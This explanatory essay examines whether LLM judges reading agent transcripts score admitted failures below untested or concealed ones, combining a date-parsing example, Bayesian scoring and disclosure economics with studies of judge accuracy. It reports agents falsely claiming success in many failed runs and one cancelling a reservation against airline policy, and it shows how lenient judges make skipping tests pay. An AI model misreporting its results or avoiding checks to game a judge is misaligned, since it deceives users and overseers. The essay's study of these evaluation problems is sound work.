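# Do AI judges that read an agent's transcript punish failures the agent found more than failures it never looked for?

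## What does a judge that reads the transcript see, and what can it not see?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The full record of a run is its transcript, which many papers call a trajectory. According to *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent's transcript contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls, file edits and commands, its attempts to check its own work, and the final response. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) writes a web agent's transcript as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ. Each o is what the browser showed at that step, each a is an action such as a click, and each r is the reasoning the agent wrote for choosing that action.

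Transcripts can run to hundreds of steps, so people who need to score thousands of them usually use a judge, a language model prompted or trained to score an agent's run. Judges differ in how much of the run they receive. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) distinguishes the outcome judge, which gets only the user's request and the agent's final reply, from the step judge, which gets every step in between.

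### Four runs of one task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that converts text such as "3 March 2023" into a date but crashes on two-digit years. The agent rewrites the function and may introduce a new bug by using a table of month lengths in which February always has 28 days. The function would then reject 29 February 2024. The task could go four ways.

- In the *clean run*, the rewrite handles leap years correctly. The agent tests a leap day, the test passes, and the agent says the function is repaired.
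- In the *fixed run*, the rewrite contains the faulty table. The agent tests a leap day and gets an error. It corrects the table, runs the test again, sees it pass, and says the function is repaired.
- In the *candid run*, the agent gets the same error and fails to remove the fault. It replies that two-digit years now work and that 29 February still does not.
- In the *untested run*, the agent tries a handful of ordinary dates, all of which pass. It never tries a leap day, and it says the function is repaired.

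The table sets out what each kind of evaluator has to go on.

| Run | Outcome judge reads | Step judge also reads | Leap-year test run by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "The function is repaired" | A leap-year test that passes | Passes |
| Fixed | "The function is repaired" | A leap-year test that fails, an edit, the same test passing | Passes |
| Candid | "29 February still fails" | A leap-year test that fails | Fails |
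| Untested | "The function is repaired" | Tests of ordinary dates that pass | Fails |

The candid run and the untested run deliver the same broken function. In the candid run the fault is a revealed failure, meaning that the transcript shows it, here through a failed test. In the untested run it is a hidden failure, because nothing in the transcript shows it directly. Other kinds of checks can also reveal a failure. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts agents' checks into running their own program, running a test framework such as pytest, and inspecting the product, for instance by re-reading an output file.

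An outcome judge receives identical text for the clean, fixed and untested runs, so it cannot tell them apart. Of the four runs, only the candid one shows it any sign of trouble. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then inserted one fault at a time into its runs. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as refunding the wrong amount, left the final reply identical. An outcome judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the fault-free originals of the same runs exactly as often, so its flags did not depend on the faults. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of 100 clean ones.

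The judge's instructions also affected the result. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty runs and on their originals fell from 100 percentage points to 69. These numbers come from one small open model and one artificial environment, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The outcome judge's gap would still be zero, because no judge can react to a difference that is missing from its input.

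A step judge can therefore see the failed test in the fixed and candid runs. Often it is also instructed to look for failures. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, includes the line "Look for any errors, inconsistencies, or failures in the execution." The failed test in the fixed and candid runs fits this description, while the untested run contains no error message.

A step judge could still find the hidden failure. The transcript includes the edit, and a careful reader could look at the table of month lengths and work out what happens on a leap day. A reader could also notice that nobody tested a leap day, which is a different skill. The closest measurement of how well judges find faults by reading is in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Li gave three judge models a bug report and the finished code change, without the transcript, for 250 issues from SWE-bench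 Verified, a benchmark that takes real issues from GitHub and grades each repair by running the repository's tests. Across 35 agent configurations, the judges accepted a median of 40% to 66% of the repairs that failed those tests, depending on the judge. Working out a fault from code is hard for these models. Reading an error message that the agent has already produced is much easier, and this difference is the main reason to suspect that judges treat found and unfound faults unequally.

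Tests that the grader runs, and that the agent usually never sees, avoid the problem. They execute the delivered function and ignore how the agent produced it, so the clean and fixed runs pass and the candid and untested runs fail. But the tests can also be wrong. Li gave another model the maintainers' solutions and had it re-examine 175 repairs that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. The model disputed the test result in 41 cases, and in 18 of those it flagged the tests as possibly requiring more than the bug report specified.

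### What people use judges for

Automatic checks like the leap-year test need separate engineering for every task and are hard to extend to new tasks or apps, as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Fixed rules can also fail good work. Lù and colleagues describe a web agent that answered a question about national parks with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, which counted as a failure because the rule accepted only the park's name. Over their whole collection, such rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. For some work, no rule exists at all. Podivilov and colleagues give the example of project documentation, where the presence of a file is weak evidence that the document is accurate or useful.

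Judges fill this gap in four ways, one of which is benchmark scoring. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the judge decides which subgoal each step served and whether the step made progress. The older OSWorld checked only the final state of the machine.

Judges can also be used for monitoring. Podivilov and colleagues run them every night on their own coding assistant to catch versions that have become worse. One of their summary reports, on a Gemini model, included final replies that claimed passing tests although the transcript showed failed build checks. An outcome judge could not have found this contradiction. Judges can also monitor an agent during the run. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) scores each step using only the information the agent had at that moment, as a judge would have to do to stop a mistake before it took effect.

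Developers also train models to imitate the runs that a judge scores well. *CUA-Universe* (2026) uses the same judge to select runs for training and to produce its headline benchmark score. A judge's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries tasks repeatedly and shifts towards whatever scored higher. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains phone-operating agents this way, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) recommends model judges for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. A mistake in benchmark scoring misplaces an agent on a leaderboard, but the same mistake in either kind of training can change how the next agent behaves.

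### How accurate judges are

Lù and colleagues carried out the first large measurement of judges for web agents. They collected 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks, had experts label each run, and compared 12 judges with the labels. Their main metric was precision, the share of runs judged successful that actually succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so training examples picked by these judges would have included about three failures for every seven successes. Some errors occurred because the judge relied too much on the agent's own account. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had applied it. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

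Later judges do better, at least in their makers' own tests. Wang and colleagues tried six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. *Darwin Mobile Agent* reports about 90% accuracy on 296 runs for the judge it uses as a reward. In *CUA-Universe*, humans confirmed 475 of the 480 runs the judge accepted as full successes and the other five as partial successes.

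Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, spent weeks refining a judge that checks screenshots against a separate list of criteria for each task. It wrongly passed only 1% of failed runs in one dataset and 8% in another, but the same strictness led it to reject nearly a third of the successful runs in both. It agreed with human labels about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other, but human labels are themselves unreliable. When annotators read the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues also rechecked 30 runs that the experts of Lù and colleagues had labelled successful, and counted eight as failures under their own guidelines.

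A judge's high score in one setting does not guarantee a high score in another. Li also had judges read customer-service conversations. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed ones. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, made the opposite error, rejecting 79% of the successful ones. Many of its stated reasons cited a procedural rule that is in the written policy but does not affect the benchmark's score.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports the sharpest disagreement between a judge that reads the transcript and a benchmark's own scoring. Im ran agents through 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customers and can change records in a database. The benchmark's scoring compares the final database, and the actions the task required, with a stored correct answer. Im's judge, the small model GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript instead.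 The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same episode, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 56.2% of episodes.

Both numbers result from the judge passing about 96% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed. A judge that passed every episode without reading it would have agreed with itself 100% of the time and with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, barely less often than the real judge did. Even a judge that passed episodes at random, at the same 96% rate, would have repeated its own verdict on about 92% of them. Repeating a verdict shows that chance plays little part in it, but not that the verdict is right, since a judge can make the same mistake every time, as this one did. In one typical episode, the agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy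 did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

The benchmark's scoring could have been wrong, so Im had two people label 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. The benchmark matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly in an estimated 82% of episodes, and the judge matched them in 58%. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 74%. Adding the airline or shop policy to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt made it harsher but no more accurate: it then marked 40 of the 55 episodes in which the humans had found nothing wrong as failures. The 56% figure therefore comes from a weak judge, but better models still have the problem.

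Overall accuracy also doesn't show which runs a judge gets wrong. A judge could pass the clean, fixed and untested runs of the date-parsing task and fail the candid one. It would be right about three of the four runs, and its one mistake would be passing the agent that did not look for failures. Real judges may lean this way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges rated failed runs as more likely to have failed when the agent admitted the failure than when it claimed success.

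The untested run and the candid run deliver the same broken function, and the clean run and the fixed run deliver the same working one. Only the candid and fixed transcripts contain a failed leap-year test. Does a judge that reads the transcripts score these two runs below their counterparts because the agent looked for a fault and found it?

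## How should a judge score a failed test, and how a missing one?

Faulty work fails tests more often than correct work does, so a judge that lowers a score after a failed test may be responding to the evidence. Whether it lowers the score too far, or scores a run without the test too high, depends on what score the evidence supports. We can calculate that score with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, if we define the score as the judge's probability that the delivered work is correct. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the work is correct, so that 80% of the runs it scores at 0.80 deliver correct work.

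### What the evidence supports

Suppose agents get 60% of tasks right, and a test passes 95% of correct work and 30% of faulty work. The test passes some faulty work because it checks for only some of the possible faults, and it fails a little correct work because tests contain mistakes too. In 100 runs where the agent runs the test once and delivers its work unchanged, 57 of the 60 correct pieces of work pass and 3 fail. Of the 40 faulty ones, 12 pass and 28 fail.

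So 69 runs show a pass, and 57 of those are correct, a share of 0.83. The other 31 show a failure, and 3 of those are correct, a share of 0.10. A calibrated judge gives exactly these scores. Write p for the share of work that is correct, a for the chance that correct work passes and b for the chance that faulty work passes. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(correct | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) = 0.57 / 0.69 ≈ 0.83

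P(correct | fail) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)) = 0.03 / 0.31 ≈ 0.10

A judge that sees no test, and has nothing else to go on, stays at 0.60.

The failure takes 0.50 off the score and the pass adds only 0.23, but passes are more than twice as common as failures here. The average score over the 100 runs is therefore 0.69 × 0.83 + 0.31 × 0.10 = 0.60, the same as with no test. This holds for any other numbers too, because multiplying each score by the probability of its test result cancels the denominators above and leaves pa + p(1 − a), which is p. So a calibrated judge neither rewards nor punishes testing on average, as long as the agent delivers the same work whether or not it tests.

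How far the score should fall after a failure depends on the test. If an unreliable test failed 30% of correct work and 70% of faulty work, 18 of 60 correct pieces and 28 of 40 faulty ones would fail, so the right score after a failure would be 18/46, or 0.39. The failed leap-year test in the date-parsing task is stronger evidence than a failure in either example, because the error shows that the function rejected a real date. A judge that made the same deduction for every error message would deduct the wrong amount in most cases.

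A missing test is neutral evidence only if agents skip the test equally often on correct and on faulty work. This follows from the definition in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), by which an observation is good news about quality if it becomes more likely as quality rises, bad news if it becomes less likely, and neutral if it is equally likely at every level of quality. The score of 0.60 depends on the two skip rates being equal, but they may differ in either direction. Careless agents may both make more faults and run fewer tests. If agents skip the test on 30% of correct work and 60% of faulty work, untested work is correct only 43% of the time (18 of 42 pieces). But agents may also skip tests on easy tasks, which they mostly get right. With the two percentages swapped, untested work is correct 75% of the time, and a judge would be right to give it 0.75.

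We can learn which of these situations a judge is in only by collecting runs in which the agent didn't test its work, running the grader's own tests on what the agent delivered, and counting how many fail.

The result about averages also depends on the score being a probability, but many judges return only a verdict of success or failure. Suppose a judge has perfectly calibrated probabilities and accepts any run whose probability of success is above 0.50. It accepts all the untested runs, which are at 0.60, but only the 69% of tested runs that show a pass. If it instead accepts only runs above 0.70, it accepts none of the untested runs and still 69% of the tested ones. The cut-off alone can therefore create a difference in acceptance rates, in either direction.

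### When skipping the test pays

Now suppose that the judge takes confident closing messages at face value and gives untested work 0.80, while only 60% of it is correct. This is over-crediting, since the score is higher than the evidence supports. For 0.80 to be right, agents would have to leave correct work untested about 2.7 times as often as faulty work. (A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, the starting odds are 1.5 to 1, and 4/1.5 is about 2.7.)

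An agent that tests its work and delivers it unchanged has an expected score of 0.60, which is 0.20 lower than if it hadn't tested. It can recover some of that loss by repairing what the test exposes. A repair succeeds if the work then passes the test. Suppose the judge gives successfully repaired work 0.83, the same as work that passed the first time, and work with a failed repair stays at 0.10. Let r be the share of repairs that succeed.

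1. The test exposes a failure in 31% of runs.
2. Each successful repair lifts the score from 0.10 to 0.83, a gain of 0.73.
3. The expected score with testing is therefore 0.60 + 0.31 × 0.73 × r, or about 0.60 + 0.226r.
4. This equals 0.80 when r = 0.20/0.226, which is about 0.88.

So the agent has to repair about 88% of the failures it finds to match the expected score it would get without testing. Even if every repair succeeds, the extra work raises its expected score by only 0.03, to 0.83.

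The judge can also rank agents in the wrong order. If repaired work is as reliable as work that passed the first time, an agent that repairs half of the failures it finds delivers correct work 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an agent that never tests. But the judge gives the first agent an average score of 0.71 and the second 0.80.

A judge can also err by marking the agent down for a failure it repaired. The table adds a judge that gives repaired work 0.70, although such work is correct 83% of the time. Each cell shows the agent's expected score.

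| Judge | No test | Test, no repair succeeds | Test, half succeed | Test, all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gives untested work 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gives repaired work 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Makes both errors | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Marking down repaired work reduces the reward for testing, but that error alone does not make testing a bad choice. Giving untested work too much credit makes skipping tests the better choice, unless the agent is very good at repairs. If a judge makes both errors, testing never benefits the agent in this example, however skilled the agent is.

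### Over-crediting and over-punishing

The penalty for revealed failure is how much lower a judge scores a run that reveals a failure than one that delivers equally good work and shows no failure. There are two ways to measure this penalty on the date-parsing task, and they test for different errors.

One way to measure the penalty is to compare the scores of the candid run and the untested run, which deliver the same broken function. With the numbers above, a calibrated judge gives 0.10 to the candid run, whose test failed, and 0.60 to the untested run. The penalty is 0.50, and all of it comes from the difference in evidence. If the judge instead gives the untested run 0.80, the penalty grows to 0.70, although the candid run's 0.10 is still correct. The extra 0.20 comes from over-crediting the untested run, so telling the judge to be kinder to failed tests would change the wrong score.

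A researcher can't tell from the size of the penalty which score is wrong. A judge that scored the untested run too high, at 0.70, and the candid run too low, at 0, would also produce a penalty of 0.70. To tell these judges apart, the researcher has to compare each score separately with the share of correct runs among those with similar evidence.

Testing leaves a calibrated judge's average score unchanged over all work but lowers it on faulty work. Faulty work that the agent tests gets 0.83 in the 30% of cases where the test misses the fault and 0.10 in the other 70%, for an average of 0.32, compared with 0.60 for untested faulty work. Testing raises the average for correct work from 0.60 to 0.79. The loss of 0.28 on the 40% of work that is faulty cancels out the gain of 0.19 on the 60% that is correct. An experimenter who collected only faulty work would therefore find that testing lowers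 scores, even if the judge were perfectly calibrated.

The candid agent's user knows not to rely on the function for 29 February, while the user of the untested function will discover this later, perhaps after the function has rejected somebody's booking. That is a good reason to value the candid run more highly, but it doesn't affect whether the work is correct. A judge that scores only correctness isn't making an error when it ranks the candid run lower, and a developer who cares about candour has to score candour separately.

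The other way to measure the penalty is to compare the clean run with the fixed run, since both deliver the same working function. The earlier failure in the fixed run was in a version of the function that no longer exists. If the judge scores the fixed run lower because of that failure, it is over-punishing. Leniency towards untested work can't explain the difference, because both agents ran the test.

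Repaired work may, however, be less reliable in general than work that passed the first time. If an agent's edits after a failure are right only half the time, work that passes on the second attempt is correct with probability 0.76 (0.475/0.625), compared with 0.83 for work that passes on the first. An agent can also adjust its code until one particular test passes without removing the underlying fault. So a judge that cannot fully evaluate the code may be justified in making a small deduction. In this example, a deduction of more than 0.07 would be too large, and a judge that could see that the two functions were identical would have no reason to deduct anything.

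### Should silence count against the agent?

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a buyer must decide what to conclude when a seller says nothing about some feature of a product. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that the buyer should assume the worst.

His example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, but may not lie. If the seller states that there are at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by stating seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and discloses the true number.

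Economists call this unravelling. If buyers assumed that an unlabelled box held an average number of apples, sellers with more than the average would label theirs. That would lower the average among the unlabelled boxes, so sellers with the next-fullest boxes would have a reason to label theirs too, and so on down to the empty box.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion in a model of a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. The salesman may conceal data but not falsify it. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only unfavourable information, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by revealing everything that matters.

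The proof uses the same fact about averages as the calculation for tests. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will be vague only when this gives the buyer an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates must average out to the true average quality, so they can be too high in some cases only if they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they are never too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by being vague.

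This argument doesn't apply to the untested run, because it assumes the agent knows the result it hasn't shown. Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, but the agent never tried a leap day, so it doesn't know what its function does on one. Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can detect concealment, which means being able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." A judge that applied the argument anyway would reason that the agent could have shown a passing leap-year test if it had one, treat the missing test as a failed one, and give the run 0.10 like any other failure.

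Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who may or may not have learned something about their firm's future value. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can pass for those who know nothing. Unravelling therefore stops partway, with managers disclosing news above a threshold and withholding the rest. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed the same idea and also found that investors' uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

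This result applies most directly to an outcome judge. Suppose that half of all agents run the test, and that they mention a pass in the reply but leave out a failure. In 1,000 runs, 500 agents never test, and 300 of them deliver correct work. Another 155 test, fail and don't mention it, and about 15 of those deliver correct work. So about 315 of the 655 replies that mention no test come with correct work, and the right score for such a reply is 0.48. That score falls as more agents test. If 90% tested, it would be 0.23, because most of the agents that mentioned no test would be hiding a failure. If all of them tested, it would be 0.10, and Grossman's argument would hold in full.

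Replies are also short, and an agent that ran ten tests may mention only three. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the least favourable reported one. An outcome judge that reads about three passing tests could reason similarly about the tests the reply leaves out.

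A step judge, by contrast, can see that no leap-year test took place, so it knows the agent has no result to conceal. If agents skip tests equally often on correct and faulty work, the right score is still 0.60. The two kinds of judge should therefore score the same untested run differently. The step judge should suspect concealment only if an agent can notice a fault without leaving a trace, for instance in reasoning that the transcript omits.

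Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether readers apply this kind of suspicion in practice. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* reports their laboratory test of the unravelling prediction, which used a simple two-player game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The experimenters also asked the players what they believed, to separate receivers who misjudged silence from those who judged it correctly but acted on it badly.

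Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling did not happen. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions matched their stated beliefs, so the main problem was that many of them believed undisclosed information was better than it was, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

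Dye's excuse for silence did not apply in this game, because the senders had the information. Receivers gave silence too much credit even though suspicion was fully justified, and senders correctly predicted how receivers would act. The condition about feedback matters for judges too, because a judge that scores transcripts one at a time does not normally learn later which untested runs were broken. But the receivers in the experiment were people, and only measurements on language models can show whether AI judges make the same mistake.

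### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

If readers trust silence too much, an obvious remedy is to make disclosure compulsory. A full transcript is similar to compulsory disclosure, because the agent cannot run a test and then leave the failure out of the record. This is only an analogy, since the economic models concern sellers, firms and their customers. Customers in these models usually depend on the seller for information about the product, while a step judge can also inspect the code. Firms also want profits, whereas an agent may not care about its score unless training has made it behave as if it did.

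Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found what they called a paradoxical effect of such rules: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, and the seller can remove that suspicion only by testing and publishing. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers know that a silent seller has not tested, so they assume average quality, which the seller can accept.

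In the test example, letting the judge read the whole transcript removes an expected gain of 0.24 from testing, even though the judge is unbiased in both cases. Suppose half of the agents run a test and hide any failure. An outcome judge then correctly gives 0.48 to a reply that doesn't mention a test. An agent that tests gets 0.83 if the test passes and 0.48 if it fails, because it can leave the failure out of its reply. Its expected score is 0.72, against 0.48 for an agent that doesn't test. When a calibrated step judge reads the whole transcript instead, both agents have an expected score of 0.60.

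*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies this to product safety, using a model in which each firm can pay a cost k to learn how much harm its product causes. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm investigates only if k is at most E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), where h is the expected harm from the product and π is the profit at that level of harm. This is the average profit of a firm that learns and discloses its risk, minus the profit of a firm whose customers assume an average risk. The difference is positive because a firm that knows its risk can set its price accordingly. Under voluntary disclosure, investigating is worth even more, since the firm can also stay silent about a bad result.

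If an agent's reward is a calibrated score, testing doesn't change its average reward, because the average score after a test equals the score without one. So unless the agent can repair what it finds, testing is unattractive if it takes even a little time or computing power.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Consumers benefit from hearing everything firms already know, but firms learn less when they have to disclose everything. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the additional testing it encourages produces enough good news to outweigh the bad news that firms suppress.

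Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, took a more favourable view of compulsory disclosure, at least for sellers. He distinguished information that can raise a thing's value from mere foreknowledge of what it is worth. People spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and compulsory disclosure by sellers is socially desirable because it removes this excess. But Shavell found that buyers, who may for example investigate land before making an offer, may not investigate unless they are free to keep silent.

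An agent delivering work resembles a seller, and the calibrated step judge treats it much as Shavell's rule would treat a seller. Testing raises the agent's expected score by 0.226r, where r is again the share of repairs that succeed. If repaired work is as reliable as other work that passes, the share of work that is correct rises by the same amount. Testing without repairing doesn't raise the expected score. So full disclosure doesn't discourage useful repairs if the judge is calibrated.

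It can still discourage tests that are useful to someone else. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers who learn that a product is dangerous can avoid buying it, but the firm isn't paid for sparing them the harm. Polinsky and Shavell therefore expected that firms would generally investigate too little, though exceptions are possible. Similarly, the user learns from the candid run's failed test when not to trust the function, but a score for correctness gives the agent no credit for this.

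A harder problem arises when the agent already suspects a fault. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's conclusion about sellers depends on both sides starting with the same information. Their example is a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in the house, that water underneath may be damaging the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and the owner or a buyer could then repair the damage. But if the law requires sellers to hand over any survey, those with the worst suspicions have a reason not to commission one, because buyers can't distinguish their houses from better ones that also haven't been surveyed. Meanwhile, some owners of sound houses pay for surveys they don't need, to set themselves apart. The rule therefore produces too few surveys where they would lead to repairs and too many elsewhere.

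The test example shows the same pattern. Suppose that agents are confident on half of their tasks, where 80% of the work is correct, and doubtful on the other half, where only 40% is. The judge can't tell the two apart, so it gives all untested work the overall average of 0.60. A doubtful agent's work passes the test 56% of the time, so if the agent tests and makes no repairs, its expected score is 0.56 × 0.83 + 0.44 × 0.10, or about 0.51. That is 0.09 less than it would get by not testing, and it would have to repair about 30% of the failures it found to make up the difference. A confident agent raises its expected score to about 0.70 by testing. The seemingly neutral score of 0.60 therefore makes agents least likely to test the work that most needs it.

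If agents do behave like this, 0.60 is also too high. When only the doubtful agents skip the test, untested work is correct 40% of the time, so it should score 0.40. Polinsky and Shavell made a similar point in a footnote. If firms differ in what they expect to find, consumers should infer from the absence of testing that a product is more harmful than average. A step judge therefore has reason to be suspicious of a missing test even though it can rule out a hidden result. This suspicion is milder than Grossman's, because it lowers the score towards the average for doubtful agents, here 0.40, rather than to the 0.10 that follows a failed test.

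These difficulties would disappear if someone could dictate which tests are run. Polinsky and Shavell noted that a government able to regulate testing perfectly could also require full disclosure without reducing what firms learn. Actual regulations cover only some tests. At the time of their paper, American rules required bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and didn't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

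## Do judges score an admitted failure below a concealed one?

In the date-parsing task, the candid agent reports that 29 February still fails, while the agent that didn't test its fix reports that the function is repaired. Laksh Advani's study *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* provides the most direct evidence on how judges treat these two kinds of report. Advani divided failed runs into false successes, in which the agent claimed to have finished the task, and honest failures, in which it made no such claim.

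An agent that falsely reports success may not be lying, because if it never tested its function, it may not know the function is broken. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which compares agents' final claims with re-graded results, makes the same point. It also notes that a benchmark that scores only the outcome gives a failed run the same score whatever the agent says about it. A judge that reads the transcript can score an admitted failure differently from a false claim of success.

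### How Advani sorted the runs

Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Im also used. The benchmark scored 8,146 of them as successes and 1,730 as failures. A program then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for two lists of phrases. The first list contained claims of success, such as "successfully" and "all set", and the second contained admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "transferred to a human" and "shall I proceed". The 616 runs with phrases from only the first list counted as false successes, the 753 with phrases from only the second counted as honest failures, and the 361 with phrases from both or neither counted as ambiguous.

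To check the labels, human readers classified 200 of these runs, half from each group, before seeing the program's labels. They agreed with the program on 91.5% of runs, and most of the 17 disagreements were on runs the readers considered ambiguous. GPT-5, given the same transcripts and definitions, agreed with the readers on only 83.5%.

The label "honest failure" also covers agents that, unlike the candid one, found no fault in their own work. An agent that ends by asking "shall I proceed?" has stopped before acting, and one that hands the customer to a human may never have tried to solve the problem.

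Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed runs on the airline tasks and 47% on the retail tasks, but only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, so a judge that accepts such claims would overrate some models far more than others.

### The reversed ranking

Advani gave five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) about 300 runs, roughly 100 each of false successes, honest failures and real successes. Each judged whether the agent had completed the customer's task and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Advani converted these into a failure score, so a "no" with confidence 0.9 became 0.9 and a "yes" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1.

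Each judge worked under five conditions:

- It read the whole transcript.
- It read the transcript without the agent's closing message.
- It read the whole transcript and had to check five points before answering, such as whether the tool results showed errors.
- It read only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results, without anything the agent wrote.
- It went through the transcript turn by turn before answering.

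For each of the 25 combinations of judge and condition, Advani calculated an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random false success gets a higher failure score than a random honest failure. Every run in this comparison failed, so a judge that recognised all the failures with equal confidence would get 0.5. All 25 values were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges gave the honest run the higher failure score in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs.

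Advani also compared average failure scores for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B. Runs with the language of honest failure scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with the language of success. Some of that gap may be deserved, because the comparison ignored outcomes and agents that really succeeded also say so. The AUROCs don't have this problem because they involve only failed runs.

The phrases that define an honest failure could also have produced the result, because they give the judge an explicit statement that something went wrong. Advani therefore repeated the analysis after removing explicit failure phrases from the honest failures. The AUROCs ranged from 0.14 to 0.32 and the gap from 0.25 to 0.36, so the reversal does not depend on those phrases.

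### Which score is wrong?

Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed the task, not how well it had behaved. The right answer for an honest failure is "no", so a high failure score is correct. If the judges made a mistake, it was giving the false successes too much credit.

The reversed ranking alone does not prove such a mistake. A judge that gave every honest failure a failure score of 0.95 and every false success 0.90 would correctly identify all of them as failures, but its AUROC would be 0. An agent's claim is also evidence, like a test result. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, 93% of those claims were true (8,146 out of 8,762). A calibrated judge with no other evidence would give a false success a failure score of 0.07 and rank nearly every honest failure as worse.

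The stronger evidence is that the judges could hardly tell false successes from real ones. Their AUROCs on this comparison ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, so runs that failed while claiming success scored about the same as runs that succeeded. The judges saw the tool calls and their results as well as the claim. In another condition, Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, which they could have compared with the tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the three, still reached an AUROC of only 0.63.

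A much simpler classifier, which Advani trained on the words of closing messages, did better than the judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled runs. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the other way round. It could also have exploited the labelling rule, since every false success contains a listed claim and not every real success does. But removing the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, and a version that read everything except the closing message did almost as well.

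So the transcripts contained evidence of these failures that the judges did not use. The low failure scores were therefore over-crediting, not just a reasonable response to thin evidence.

### Wording or actions?

Advani attributes the reversal to the confident language of false successes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the range of 0.18 to 0.30 includes the condition in which the judges read nothing the agent wrote, so they must also have reacted to what the agents did. One likely clue is the transfer of a customer to a human, which in tau2-bench is a tool call and so stays visible when the agent's messages are removed. A transfer usually means that the agent did not finish the task.

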